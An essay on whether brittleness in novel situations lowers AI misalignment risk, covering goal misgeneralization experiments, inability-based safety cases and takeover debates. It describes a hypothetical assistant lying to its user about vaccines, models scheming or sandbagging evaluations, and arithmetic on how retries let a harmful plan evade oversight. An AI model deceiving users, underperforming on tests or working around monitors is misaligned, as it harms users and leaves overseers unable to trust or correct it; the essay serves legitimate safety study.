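# Does AI that keeps failing in unfamiliar situations carry less misalignment risk or more?

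## Two ways to fail in an unfamiliar situation

Developers train a modern AI system by putting it through many situations, scoring what it does in each, and adjusting it until the scores are good. The training distribution is the range of those situations, together with how often each kind comes up. A situation that differs from it in some relevant way is called out-of-distribution, unfamiliar or novel. Most systems run into such situations once people start to use them. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that for many applications developers cannot feasibly collect training data that match the conditions of use. Performance often drops in unfamiliar situations, sometimes badly.

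People who think about AI systems pursuing harmful ends disagree about how failure in unfamiliar situations affects the risk. Some find it reassuring, because a system that falters in new situations seems unlikely to carry out a harmful plan in a world full of them. Others suspect that a system's skills will carry over to new situations while its goals and safety training will not. Much of the disagreement arises because a system can fail in an unfamiliar situation in two different ways.

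### The assistant that kept booking restaurants

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, a developer trains an AI assistant to arrange Alice's social life. Alice likes to meet her friends over dinner, so during training the right answer is a restaurant booking. Both "arrange Alice's meetings where she prefers" and "arrange Alice's meetings in restaurants" fit the training data equally well as descriptions of the assistant's job. Then the pandemic arrives and Alice wants video calls. The assistant is now out-of-distribution, because there was never a pandemic during training.

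The system might act incompetently and achieve nothing in particular, which is a capability failure. To extend the example, suppose it has hardly ever handled a video link, and it now sends out blank invitations, books two calls for the same hour and gives up.

The assistant might instead keep all its skill and go on reserving tables. In a dialogue Shah, Varma and colleagues wrote to illustrate this, Alice asks for a video call, and the assistant reminds her how much she has missed the curry at her usual place. When she says she would rather not get sick, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease, and she gives in. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent but pursues something other than the intended goal.

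This can happen without any scoring mistake by the developer. Alice wanted those dinners, so the training signal was right every time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that goal misgeneralization can occur even when developers specify the goal perfectly, and distinguishes it from goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what people want. A developer who awarded a point for every restaurant booking would have misspecified the goal, and would get an assistant that pushes restaurants even without a pandemic.

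A real agent that failed both ways shows why the difference matters for harm. Shah, Varma and colleagues tested a program in a simulated 3D world, where it had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it skilfully followed that bot past every obstacle and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe its own running score. It earned a large negative score, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

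Safety training is meant to make a model refuse to do harm, keep to its permissions and be honest. For Alice's assistant, it might include examples that teach it not to spend her money without asking and not to lie. These examples come from a limited range of situations, so an assistant that learned not to lie about prices may still lie about vaccines. Because developers intend the restraints as much as the task, a lapse of safety training in a system that otherwise works well is a failure of goal rather than skill.

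### What "goal" means here

Under these definitions, saying that the assistant has restaurants as its goal makes no claim about its inner life. Shah, Varma and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal in a given setting if an observer can view it as doing the corresponding task well there. They state that the definition requires neither an internal representation of the goal nor a "desire" to pursue it.

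Langosco and colleagues turn the same idea into a statistical test. The test compares two probabilities for τ, the full record of what a system did in the new environment. The first, p_agent(τ), assumes the system is an "agent", whose actions serve some objective, and averages over many candidate objectives. The second, p_device(τ), assumes it is a "device", a rule for acting that nobody has optimised for anything. The failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the system scores low on the intended objective and, on average, p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ). They did the full calculation in a small grid world. In their video-game experiments, they instead proposed a goal that fitted the behaviour. For example, one agent had always found its coin at the end of a level, and it kept running to the end after the researchers moved the coin.

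The two definitions differ on one kind of case. Shah, Varma and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the system could also have achieved the intended goal in the new situation. Langosco and colleagues set no such condition. Suppose Alice's assistant cannot arrange video calls but is still very good at getting people into restaurants. Shah, Varma and colleagues would call this a capability failure, while Langosco and colleagues would call it goal misgeneralization. The definition from Langosco and colleagues seems better for judging danger, because Alice ends up in the restaurant whether or not the assistant could have done otherwise.

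### Misalignment risk and accidents

Either kind of failure can happen without causing a catastrophe. Misalignment risk is the risk of serious harm from an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. An accident is harm caused by a mistake rather than by an unintended goal.

Definitions of misalignment vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reserves the word for harm that a system "knowingly" causes against the developer's intent, though it uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias that the model has learned as a kind of instinct. The paper contrasts misalignment with mistakes, which can also cause serious harm. In its example, an AI agent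 (a system that takes actions with tools over many steps and does not only answer questions) is running a power grid, overloads a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance, and causes an outage.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds that the definitions of misalignment share the idea of goals or behaviour that people did not intend or would not want. It also argues that misalignment in this weak sense gives little support to predictions that AI will disempower humanity, which need something much stronger. Alice's assistant, for example, is misaligned by the ordinary definitions and might make her ill, but nobody would expect it to seize power. Goal misgeneralization is one way a system can acquire an unintended goal. How much harm follows depends on the goal and on how capable the system is.

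### Four outcomes

Skill may hold or fail in an unfamiliar situation, and so may the goal, which gives four combinations.

| | Goal holds | Goal fails |
|---|---|---|
| Skill holds | Intended behaviour: the assistant offers a video call and sets it up. | Goal misgeneralization: the assistant talks Alice into a restaurant and books the table. |
| Skill fails | Capability failure: the assistant tries to set up the call and sends the link to the wrong people. An accident may follow. | Capability failure: the assistant goes after a restaurant table, cannot cope with the new booking rules, and gets nowhere. |

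The two cells in the bottom row can be hard to tell apart. A system whose behaviour is completely incoherent shows no goal, so an observer with only that behaviour to go on cannot tell which cell it belongs in. Some failed attempts still show what the system was aiming for. When they don't, one can ask what the system would pursue if it regained its skill, for instance through a better prompt or a little extra training. That question has an answer in principle, but a tester cannot find it just by watching the system fail.

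Both sides of the dispute mostly focus on the right-hand column. People who find brittleness reassuring are thinking of the lower right cell, where the goal has gone wrong but has no effect, while those who find it alarming are thinking of the upper right cell.

A clear statement of the reassuring position comes from titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum. *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* is titotal's essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least roughly human ability across most fields. A commenter summarised the essay as arguing that neither an AGI's alignment, the match between its goals and the intended ones, nor its ability to achieve its goals will generalise well to situations unlike those it was trained on. In reply, titotal agreed and added that imperfect ability "may give us enough breathing room"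 to make alignment good enough to avert extinction. The strongest short version of the position is that overpowering humanity would take a long chain of steps in fields where no system has had the chance to practise. A system with patchy skill will fail at one of them, and its failed attempt will put people on guard before a more capable system comes along. This is a version of the inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it lacks the skills needed to cause the harm in question.

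Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, took the opposing position in 2022, writing that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". In *A central AI alignment problem*, he argues that many different kinds of training teach a system the same general lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, and that those lessons carry over to new fields. No comparably strong force pulls the system's objectives towards the ones its developers chose. He concludes that when a system's skills reach far beyond its training, the good behaviour its developers saw in training will not carry over.

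These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Soares's claim applies only once capabilities have started to generalise really well, while *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* is about early AGI and grants that a later system could be a threat. A person could accept both, and would then expect a period of harmless floundering followed by a dangerous period. A more hopeful view also belongs in the left-hand column. *Sharp left turn discourse*, a review from January 2025, reports the argument that "alignment generalizes farther", because a system with a robust motivation to be obedient or helpful can let that motivation guide it in a wide variety of situations. The review questions whether training produces such a motivation.

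### Why a failure rate does not settle it

Even if a tester proves that a system is brittle, it may still be unclear which cell its failures fall into. The figures that follow are illustrative and do not measure any real system.

Suppose Alice's assistant faces 100 unfamiliar situations. Its skill fails in 60 of them and its goal fails in 40. The number of situations in which it competently pursues a wrong goal then depends entirely on how often both failures occur in the same situation.

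| Situations out of 100 | Every goal failure falls where skill also fails | Goal and skill fail independently | Every goal failure falls where skill holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill holds, goal holds | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| Skill holds, goal fails | 0 | 16 | 40 |
| Skill fails, goal holds | 20 | 36 | 60 |
| Skill fails, goal fails | 40 | 24 | 0 |

The assistant is equally brittle in all three columns, but the number of dangerous situations is 0, 16 and 40. Measuring how often the assistant succeeds does not help much either. If the failures are independent, it does what Alice wants in 24 situations out of 100. A different assistant, whose skill holds in only 24 situations and whose goal holds in all of them, also succeeds in 24, but it never competently pursues a wrong goal.

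There is no particular reason to treat the independent column as the default. In *The bullseye framework*, titotal draws a similar four-way table for whole AI systems, sorted by whether they are motivated to destroy or enslave humanity and whether they are able to. titotal warns that the two properties may be correlated, so we can't find the probability that a system has both by multiplying their separate probabilities. For example, a weak system might be less inclined to attempt a takeover because it correctly judges that it would lose. The correlation could just as well be negative, with more capable systems less inclined to try.

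The overlap between capability failures and goal misgeneralization also shifts as skill improves. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system that plans using two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that rates those results. Better predictions will probably reduce capability failures. But they can make goal misgeneralization worse if the ratings are skewed, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

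Suppose the assistant's skill in the example improves until it holds in 70 of the 100 situations, while its goal still fails in 40. Skill now fails in only 30 situations, so at least 10 of the 40 goal failures must be competent. If the two kinds of failure are independent, 28 are competent, and the maximum is still 40. Once skill holds in all 100 situations, all 40 goal failures are competent, even if none was before the skill improved.

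## How incompetence blocks a harmful plan, and when it stops doing so

A system with a wrong goal can become dangerous well before it can handle every unfamiliar situation, because it only has to handle each step of one harmful plan. People who are reassured by failures in unfamiliar situations think this is still hard when the plan is long and mostly unpractised, especially if each failure gives people a chance to notice and shut the system down.

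### Why proponents expect the plan to fail

In *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, titotal argues that AGI will probably have flaws, since all complex software has bugs and all humans have mental flaws. Developers will fix the flaws that hurt a system at its main job, but they have little reason to fix the rest. *The bullseye framework* gives the example of Bobby Fischer, the chess champion whose conspiracy theories didn't hurt his chess. A system that runs factories could likewise be brilliant at logistics and hopeless at geopolitics.

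Such a system could try to correct itself by experiment, but it would rely on its flawed judgement to do so. titotal imagines an AI that is almost certain the Earth is flat and responds to contrary evidence by believing in ever more elaborate conspiracies.

Timothy Lee, a journalist with a master's degree in computer science, puts more weight on how hard the world is to predict. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he reviews a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They say developers can't control what training produces because some processes, such as evolution, are too complex for anyone to predict in detail. Lee agrees, but thinks this also counts against their scenario of an AI that quickly masters biology. If living things, wars and elections are that complex, even a superintelligent system would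 have to run real experiments, which are slow and often go wrong. It would also start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, which could ask the second-best AI for advice.

In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin withdraws her earlier argument that machine-learning models lack some special ingredient of intelligence, but she still holds that mastery of the physical world has to come through interacting with it.

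The philosopher Nick Bostrom's reply to Lee appears in an earlier Understanding AI essay, *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. Bostrom said that a smarter system could search a huge range of designs and pick one that will work despite the uncertainty, as Lego bricks fit together without anyone measuring them. Lee answers that a good idea is a tiny part of the work. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb, and people won't help an AI with that kind of labour unless they understand what the work is for. Bostrom still seems right that the number of unfamiliar steps isn't fixed. A system that knows its weaknesses can look for a plan that avoids them, although it might also misjudge what they are.

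titotal also expects people to learn from failed attempts. A system that tries to take over and loses would give the world what titotal calls a warning shot. People would then watch for that plan and put more money and effort into safety, so the next system would be less likely to win and less likely to want to try. A sensible system might prefer to wait until it was stronger, but waiting is risky if a more capable rival with different goals could appear at any time. titotal therefore expects some systems to rebel too early, and thinks that the level of skill needed to escape and attack is much lower than the level needed to win.

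### What retries do to the odds

Suppose a plan has 32 steps, all of them necessary, and a system succeeds at each step 90% of the time, regardless of how it does on the others. The system would seem rather good to someone who watched a single step, but it completes the whole plan with probability 0.9³² ≈ 0.034, or about 3%.

Small gains in skill change this result a great deal. The same plan succeeds 52% of the time if the system gets each step right 98% of the time, and 72% of the time at 99%. Shorter plans are also much more likely to succeed. At 90% per step, a 5-step plan succeeds 59% of the time. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) warns that a short run of actions, such as leaking a dangerous model, might be enough for a catastrophe.

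If the system can retry each of the 32 steps once, it fails a step only when both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The success rate per step rises to 99%, and the plan succeeds about 72% of the time.

This assumes that nobody notices the first failure. If people notice half of all failed steps and shut the system down whenever they do, the chance of getting through a step is 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.945, and the whole plan succeeds 16% of the time.

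Some plans don't allow a second go at a single step but do let the system start again from the beginning. Let p be the chance that one complete attempt succeeds, here 0.034, and let d be the chance that people notice a failed attempt and put a stop to things. Each attempt ends in success with probability p, or in a noticed failure with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise the system tries again. The chance that it eventually succeeds is

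p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If people notice 5% of failed attempts, this comes to about 42%. If they notice half, it is about 7%.

| What the system can do after a failure | People notice no failures | People notice 5% of failures | People notice half of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Retry each step once | 72% | 63% | 16% |
| Restart the whole plan as often as it likes | 100% | 42% | 7% |

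The figures are hypothetical, but they suggest that once a system can retry, a plan's length gives people little protection unless they are good at noticing failures. The 3% figure applies only if the system gets a single attempt.

### Gaps that no retry can fill

Retries help only if failures are independent. A system that occasionally misreads an instruction will probably read it correctly the second time, but one that lacks a skill the task requires will fail every time.

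Suppose again that the system has a 10% chance of failing at each step, but this time it fails because the step requires something it can't do. The chance that the plan contains no such step is 0.9³², so a first attempt still succeeds about 3% of the time. The retry no longer helps, because in the other 97% of cases the plan fails on every attempt. It also fails for every copy of the system, since the copies all lack the same abilities.

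Real systems presumably fail both from consistent gaps in ability and from random slips. If each step of a plan has just a 2% chance of hitting a consistent gap, the chance of eventual success can't exceed 52%, even with unlimited retries and nobody watching. The argument that incompetence blocks harmful plans is therefore much stronger if failures in unfamiliar situations come from consistent gaps than if they come from random slips. Researchers have begun to measure how much of models' error is random.

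A gap can also close if the system finds a different route, as Bostrom suggests, or if someone gives it the missing information or a better tool. The developer might even replace the system with a more capable model.

### The inability argument as a safety case

Developers use a more formal version of this reasoning when they decide whether to release a model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers can base this argument on the system's inability to cause a catastrophe. A "red team", a group assigned to think like attackers, lists the ways the system could cause one. It then designs simpler proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the real strategies. The developers train the system specifically on these tasks.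 If it still fails, and will keep failing for as long as it is in use, they conclude that it could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards.

titotal gives general reasons to expect gaps in a future system's abilities, but a developer has to find a gap in a particular model and show that it would block every dangerous plan.

For scheming, which means covertly pursuing unintended ends while appearing to comply, Balesni and colleagues break the risk into three factors:

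P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes the outcome, if it schemes).

An inability argument can be about the first factor or the third. A "scheming inability" case is an argument that the model can't reason its way to a covert strategy and carry it out. A "harm inability" case is an argument that even if the model schemes, it lacks the skills to do catastrophic damage. Neither argument depends on the middle factor, so both can hold even if the model's goals are bad.

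*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents a scheming inability case (an argument that a model isn't capable of harmful scheming) and tests seven models available in 2025. They argue that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. The first is stealth, the ability to get round oversight, at the level of the most skilled humans. They chose this level because companies' ordinary checks on employees have stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging them. The second is basic situational awareness, the ability to work out its own circumstances and use them. Because the model would need both, showing that it lacks either one is enough to make the case.

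Phuong and colleagues wrote 5 tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. They gave the models clear instructions, for example to act stealthily or break rules, to measure their ability rather than their willingness. Each model had 50 attempts at each test. To pass a stealth test, a model had to do better than the top half of the human participants. To pass a test of situational awareness, it had to succeed in at least a fifth of its attempts. That threshold makes sense if a system can retry, because with a 20% success rate, ten unnoticed attempts produce at least one success 89% of the time.

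The safety case holds if a model passes fewer than 9 of the 11 situational awareness tests or fewer than 4 of the 5 stealth tests. The best models passed 3 of the situational awareness tests and 2 of the stealth tests. Phuong and colleagues concluded that these models could not cause severe harm by scheming, and extended the conclusion to each model's immediate successors.

The argument rests mostly on situational awareness, because that result is more secure than the one for stealth. Halving the pass mark for situational awareness would raise the best score only from 3 to 4, still far from 9. On stealth, a lower pass mark could bring the score to 3, one short of the limit, and the individual models between them already passed 3 of the 5. Some of the human comparison groups had only five or seven people.

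On 4 of the 11 tests there, no model succeeded even once in dozens of tries. The agents often failed because they didn't notice a limit on what they could do, or didn't look for a way to change it. When Phuong and colleagues told them about the relevant settings, success rose dramatically, so a little information was enough to fill most of the gap.

The stealth failures are consistent with a long plan breaking down. The models could carry out one-step strategies, but they couldn't work out what to do in a complicated situation with little guidance, or follow a coherent strategy over 100 turns.

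### How far failure under novelty persists

Models have improved a great deal since then, including in situations designed to be new to them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions that, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, challenges AI agents "to adapt on the fly to novel interactive environments". The agents in the tests of situational awareness failed at something similar. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, the software set-up that ARC Prize uses to compare models.

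Astra scored even higher, 99.9%, with a "Provider Adapter", a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. EconoTimes reported that score in late October 2026, along with the same Standard result. On either figure, this kind of novelty stops a leading model far less often than it did in the spring. But the games are still small, self-contained worlds, and a model can fail in them even when no one is trying to stop it.

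The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a test that is closer to a long harmful plan. A complete attack on its simulated computer network takes 32 steps. The institute reported complete attacks in 3 of 10 runs, and later in 6 of 10. If all the steps were equally hard and failures were independent, these results would mean success rates of about 96.3% and 98.4% per step. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance, but even 3 in 10 is far above the 3% that a 90% success rate per step would give. Developers also train and test their models heavily on computer security, so the steps may not be very unfamiliar.

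Agents seem to do worse at open-ended work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are a very small sample, but they fit the unevenness that titotal predicts, with strong skill at the practised parts of a job and a failure elsewhere that spoils the result.

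Critics doubt that such unevenness will last. A commenter on *The bullseye framework* pointed out that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything, whereas a person usually improves in one or two fields at a time. If general-purpose models improve at almost everything at once, they will soon manage the steps of a plan that they now fail at. There are exceptions. In the newsletter issue *AI #197*, Zvi judges that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is more intelligent but less useful in many ways. That is one reviewer's impression of one model, and the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores seems to be better evidence of the general trend.

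### Can a test show that a model is unable?

The main objection to the inability argument is that tests can't prove a model is unable to do something, although a single success shows that it can. A failure might only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt, gave the model poor tools or stopped too early.

On ARC-AGI-3, for example, what looked like a lack of ability came partly from how models were tested. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. OpenAI has an obvious interest in high scores for its own model, but the gap between Astra's two scores shows the same effect.

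A model that is able to succeed may also fail every attempt in a test by chance. In one of the stealth tests, several models had no successes in 50 attempts. Phuong and colleagues calculate that this is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7.1%. A system with that rate would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the red team is unlikely to list every dangerous strategy or to find the best software to build around the model. Zvi says more bluntly that anyone who offers a fixed list of the things AI will do is starting from a bad premise.

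Proponents can reply that they don't need a proof. Clymer and colleagues ask for the probability of catastrophe to fall below an acceptable level, such as 0.1%, and testers can do a lot to make a model's failures informative. They can make the test much easier than the real task, as Phuong and colleagues did, so that a model that fails the test would almost certainly fail the real task too. They can also train the model on demonstrations of success. If it still fails, Clymer and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that it can't do the task, at least with the strategies that the demonstrations cover.

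This seems a good answer to the worry about careless testing, and OpenAI's result shows why a developer should have to give it. A model's failure under one standard prompt is very little evidence that it can't do the task. Phuong and colleagues tuned their prompts only for Google's Gemini models and reused them for the others, and they say they are less confident in the results for those other models.

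The reply is weaker against a model that fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Phuong and colleagues took no measures against it. Balesni and colleagues suggest showing that the model isn't capable of sandbagging, but they admit that this is circular when the test measures the abilities that sandbagging requires. Training on demonstrations might force a model to reveal its skill. However, in a task with many steps, the model's own actions soon lead it into situations that the demonstrations didn't cover, where it might notice the change and go back to underperforming. Unfamiliar situations can therefore cause problems even for the test of inability. This is probably not a serious worry for a weak model, because a model that couldn't manage one-step deceptions is unlikely to be faking its results well, but it becomes more serious as models improve.

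Test results showing that models lack an ability also go out of date quickly. Phuong and colleagues expected models to get better at situational awareness soon, and the later rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is a good reason not to assume that the scores of 3 and 2 in their study apply to models from late 2026. Balesni and colleagues recommend repeating the tests each time general capability rises by a set amount, partly to make an unexplained drop in a larger model's score easier to notice.

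The argument is therefore more reassuring the longer the gaps last. titotal thinks that AI will spend a very long time unable to defeat humanity, which would give people time to make it safe, improve their defences or stop building it. Critics point to Go, where programs went from beating good players to beating everyone within months. titotal replies that taking over the world would be more like driving than like playing Go. A Go program can practise against itself at machine speed, titotal argues, while self-driving cars took far longer than expected because they had to cope with freak events on real roads.

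A commenter on *The bullseye framework* objects that even a slow and incompetent system would win in the end if people had already lost control. That seems right if people do nothing with the extra time. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely at first on models being unable to cause a catastrophe and then, as models become more capable, on control measures that would stop a model even if it tried to cause harm. After that, developers would need evidence that a model able to cause a catastrophe can be trusted not to.

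## Experiments in which skill survived and the goal did not

The first evidence that a system can keep its skill in a new situation but lose its goal came from small video games. Langosco and colleagues studied networks that each learned a single game from scratch. These results are old by the standards of late 2026, but they are still useful because the researchers controlled exactly what changed between training and testing, which is far harder to do with a large language model.

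### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The game's designers did not mean to mislead agents, but they put the coin at the far right of every level, so getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end earned the same reward.

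Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels of a game in which the coin was at the end of the level. In testing, they put the coin in random places within the agent's reach. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it kept running to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. In a capability failure, the agent died or got stuck, and reached neither the coin nor the end of the level. In goal misgeneralization, it reached the end but missed the coin. They conclude that goal misgeneralization can be a significant problem even when capability failures are rare. However, they measured capability failures on levels where the coin was usually in its original place, and goal misgeneralization on levels where they had moved it.

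In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on the original levels got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A character running to the right will hit many coins by accident, so this rate doesn't show that the agent was seeking the coin. Langosco and colleagues allowed for such accidents by working out how often an agent would collect the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. Their own agent missed the coin less often than such an agent would, so it may have been slightly attracted to it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, making the coin invisible hardly changed their agent's score.

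Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and more randomness reduced it further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. But a developer has no reason to vary the coin's position without first realising that it matters.

Moving the coin in CoinRun leaves the jumps and enemies unchanged, so there was little reason for the agent's skill to fail. The experiment shows that an agent can keep its skill but not its goal when a change affects only the goal, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar situations are like that.

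### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. In testing, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. This habit was harder to remove than the one in CoinRun. When the researchers placed the cheese in a wider area during training, the mouse kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

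Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to supervise the mouse. In 80% of queries, the model pointed out that the training could not distinguish the cheese from its location. They then retrained the mouse using the model's preferences between pairs of runs, which reduced the failure in 7 of 10 settings. Retraining did not help when the cheese had always been in one spot. The training score did not reveal the failures that remained in testing, because the retrained mouse got the maximum score in every setting.

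In a second maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. At test time the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). Both choices are consistent with the training, so choosing the gem is a failure only if the developer wanted the agent to seek lines.

In the last game, each chest took one key to open, and only opening chests earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys shown in its on-screen inventory.

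The wrong goal is less clear here because the agent did open some chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used the average number of keys the agent carried as a stand-in for that goal. The levels that revealed the failure had at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably overvaluing keys. The paper concludes that its agents kept enough skill to pursue the wrong goal.

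### Telling a wrong goal from no goal

In each of these games, someone watching the agent had to judge that it was pursuing something. The agent-and-device test from Langosco and colleagues would replace that judgement with a calculation. Its two probabilities are weighted sums:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here p(τ | R) is the chance that a system pursuing the objective R would produce the record τ, and η(R) is the weight given to R in advance. The second line uses the same two quantities for each unoptimised rule d. When the reward is low, a first sum larger than the second points to goal misgeneralization.

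They tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. Every accessible square was a possible goal, and a device was a lookup table that gave a move for whatever lay directly ahead. They scripted four kinds of behaviour, with the following results. A smaller number in the middle columns means a more probable record.

| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agent(τ) | −log p_device(τ) | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
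| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets the path it has memorised | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test classifies only the wandering system as having no goal. It gives the system with the wrong goal and the system with the right one the same 0.9999 probability of having a goal, so telling those two apart also requires looking at reward, which is low for the system with the wrong goal.

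The result is reassuring about the definition, but the researchers wrote these behaviours to fit the categories. They admit that in larger environments, sensible weights for the objectives are hard to choose and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

### Why skill has to come first

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be diverse enough for the system to learn robust skills, and there must be a proxy, an objective that correlates with the intended one in training but not in the new situation. Even when both conditions hold, the system may learn the intended goal.

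The first condition, varied training, matters for anyone who finds brittleness reassuring. Without it, an agent tends to memorise a sequence of moves that stops working when the situation changes. Such an agent can't competently pursue any goal in the new situation, including a wrong one. Varied training makes the agent less brittle, but it also makes goal misgeneralization possible. Developers have good reason to use it anyway, and Langosco and colleagues think almost every real-world problem requires it.

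The CoinRun training levels varied the obstacles widely, which gave the agent its skill, but kept the coin's position fixed, so nothing taught the agent that the coin was what counted. Nait El Barj and Sautory list insufficient diversity as something that allows goal misgeneralization, which is true of diversity in the coin's position but not in the obstacles.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that failed because its own growing skill put it in an unfamiliar situation, without any change by the researchers. The agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. While it was too clumsy to threaten the trees, getting better at chopping served both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it had got better, it cut down every tree in most of its environments and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some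 standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, it drove them extinct and could not recover.

The second condition is usually easy to meet, as a toy example from Shah and colleagues shows. An assistant watches Alice choose flights and looks for weights on price, stops and night travel that would explain her choices. The table shows one of those choices scored in two ways.

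| Flight | Alice's real weights (price −1, stop −5, night −3) | Weights the assistant might learn (price +1, stop −5, night +2) |
|---|---|---|
| Price 7, non-stop, at night (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Price 4, one stop, at night | −12 | 1 |
| Price 8, one stop, by day | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights rank Alice's choice first because both strongly penalise stops. To extend the example, suppose all the flights are non-stop. The assistant with the learned weights will book the more expensive of two night flights, because those weights imply that she prefers higher prices.

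*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if training fits two substantially different goals equally well, it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new situations. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is, which depends on the goals a network tends to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or yield reward more often.

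### A language model that asked "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues' definition covers any system that learns, including those that never receive a reward. It adds the requirement that the system could have achieved the intended goal. They count a system as able to do a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or some extra training, would get it to do the task well.

One of their examples uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt with ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks the user for the value of each letter in a sum such as j + o − 6, then works out the answer. Every sample had two letters. Gopher also did well on sums with one or three. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" After the user told it, it answered 8.

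Gopher could clearly do the addition, so the extra requirement seems to be met. Shah and colleagues describe the goal it picked up as asking at least one question before answering, although the prompt had told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. This is harmless, but it shows the pattern in a language model that learned the task from only a few examples.

### Which goal, and how often?

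Several goals usually fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have learned to go right, or it might have learned to go to the tall wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, which is evidence against the wall being its goal.

A second part of the network, called the critic, learns during training to estimate how much reward is still to come. The critic gave the highest values to positions next to the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference. The critic and the part that chose the moves had therefore learned different wrong goals, so a phrase such as "its goal is to go right" describes only the system's behaviour.

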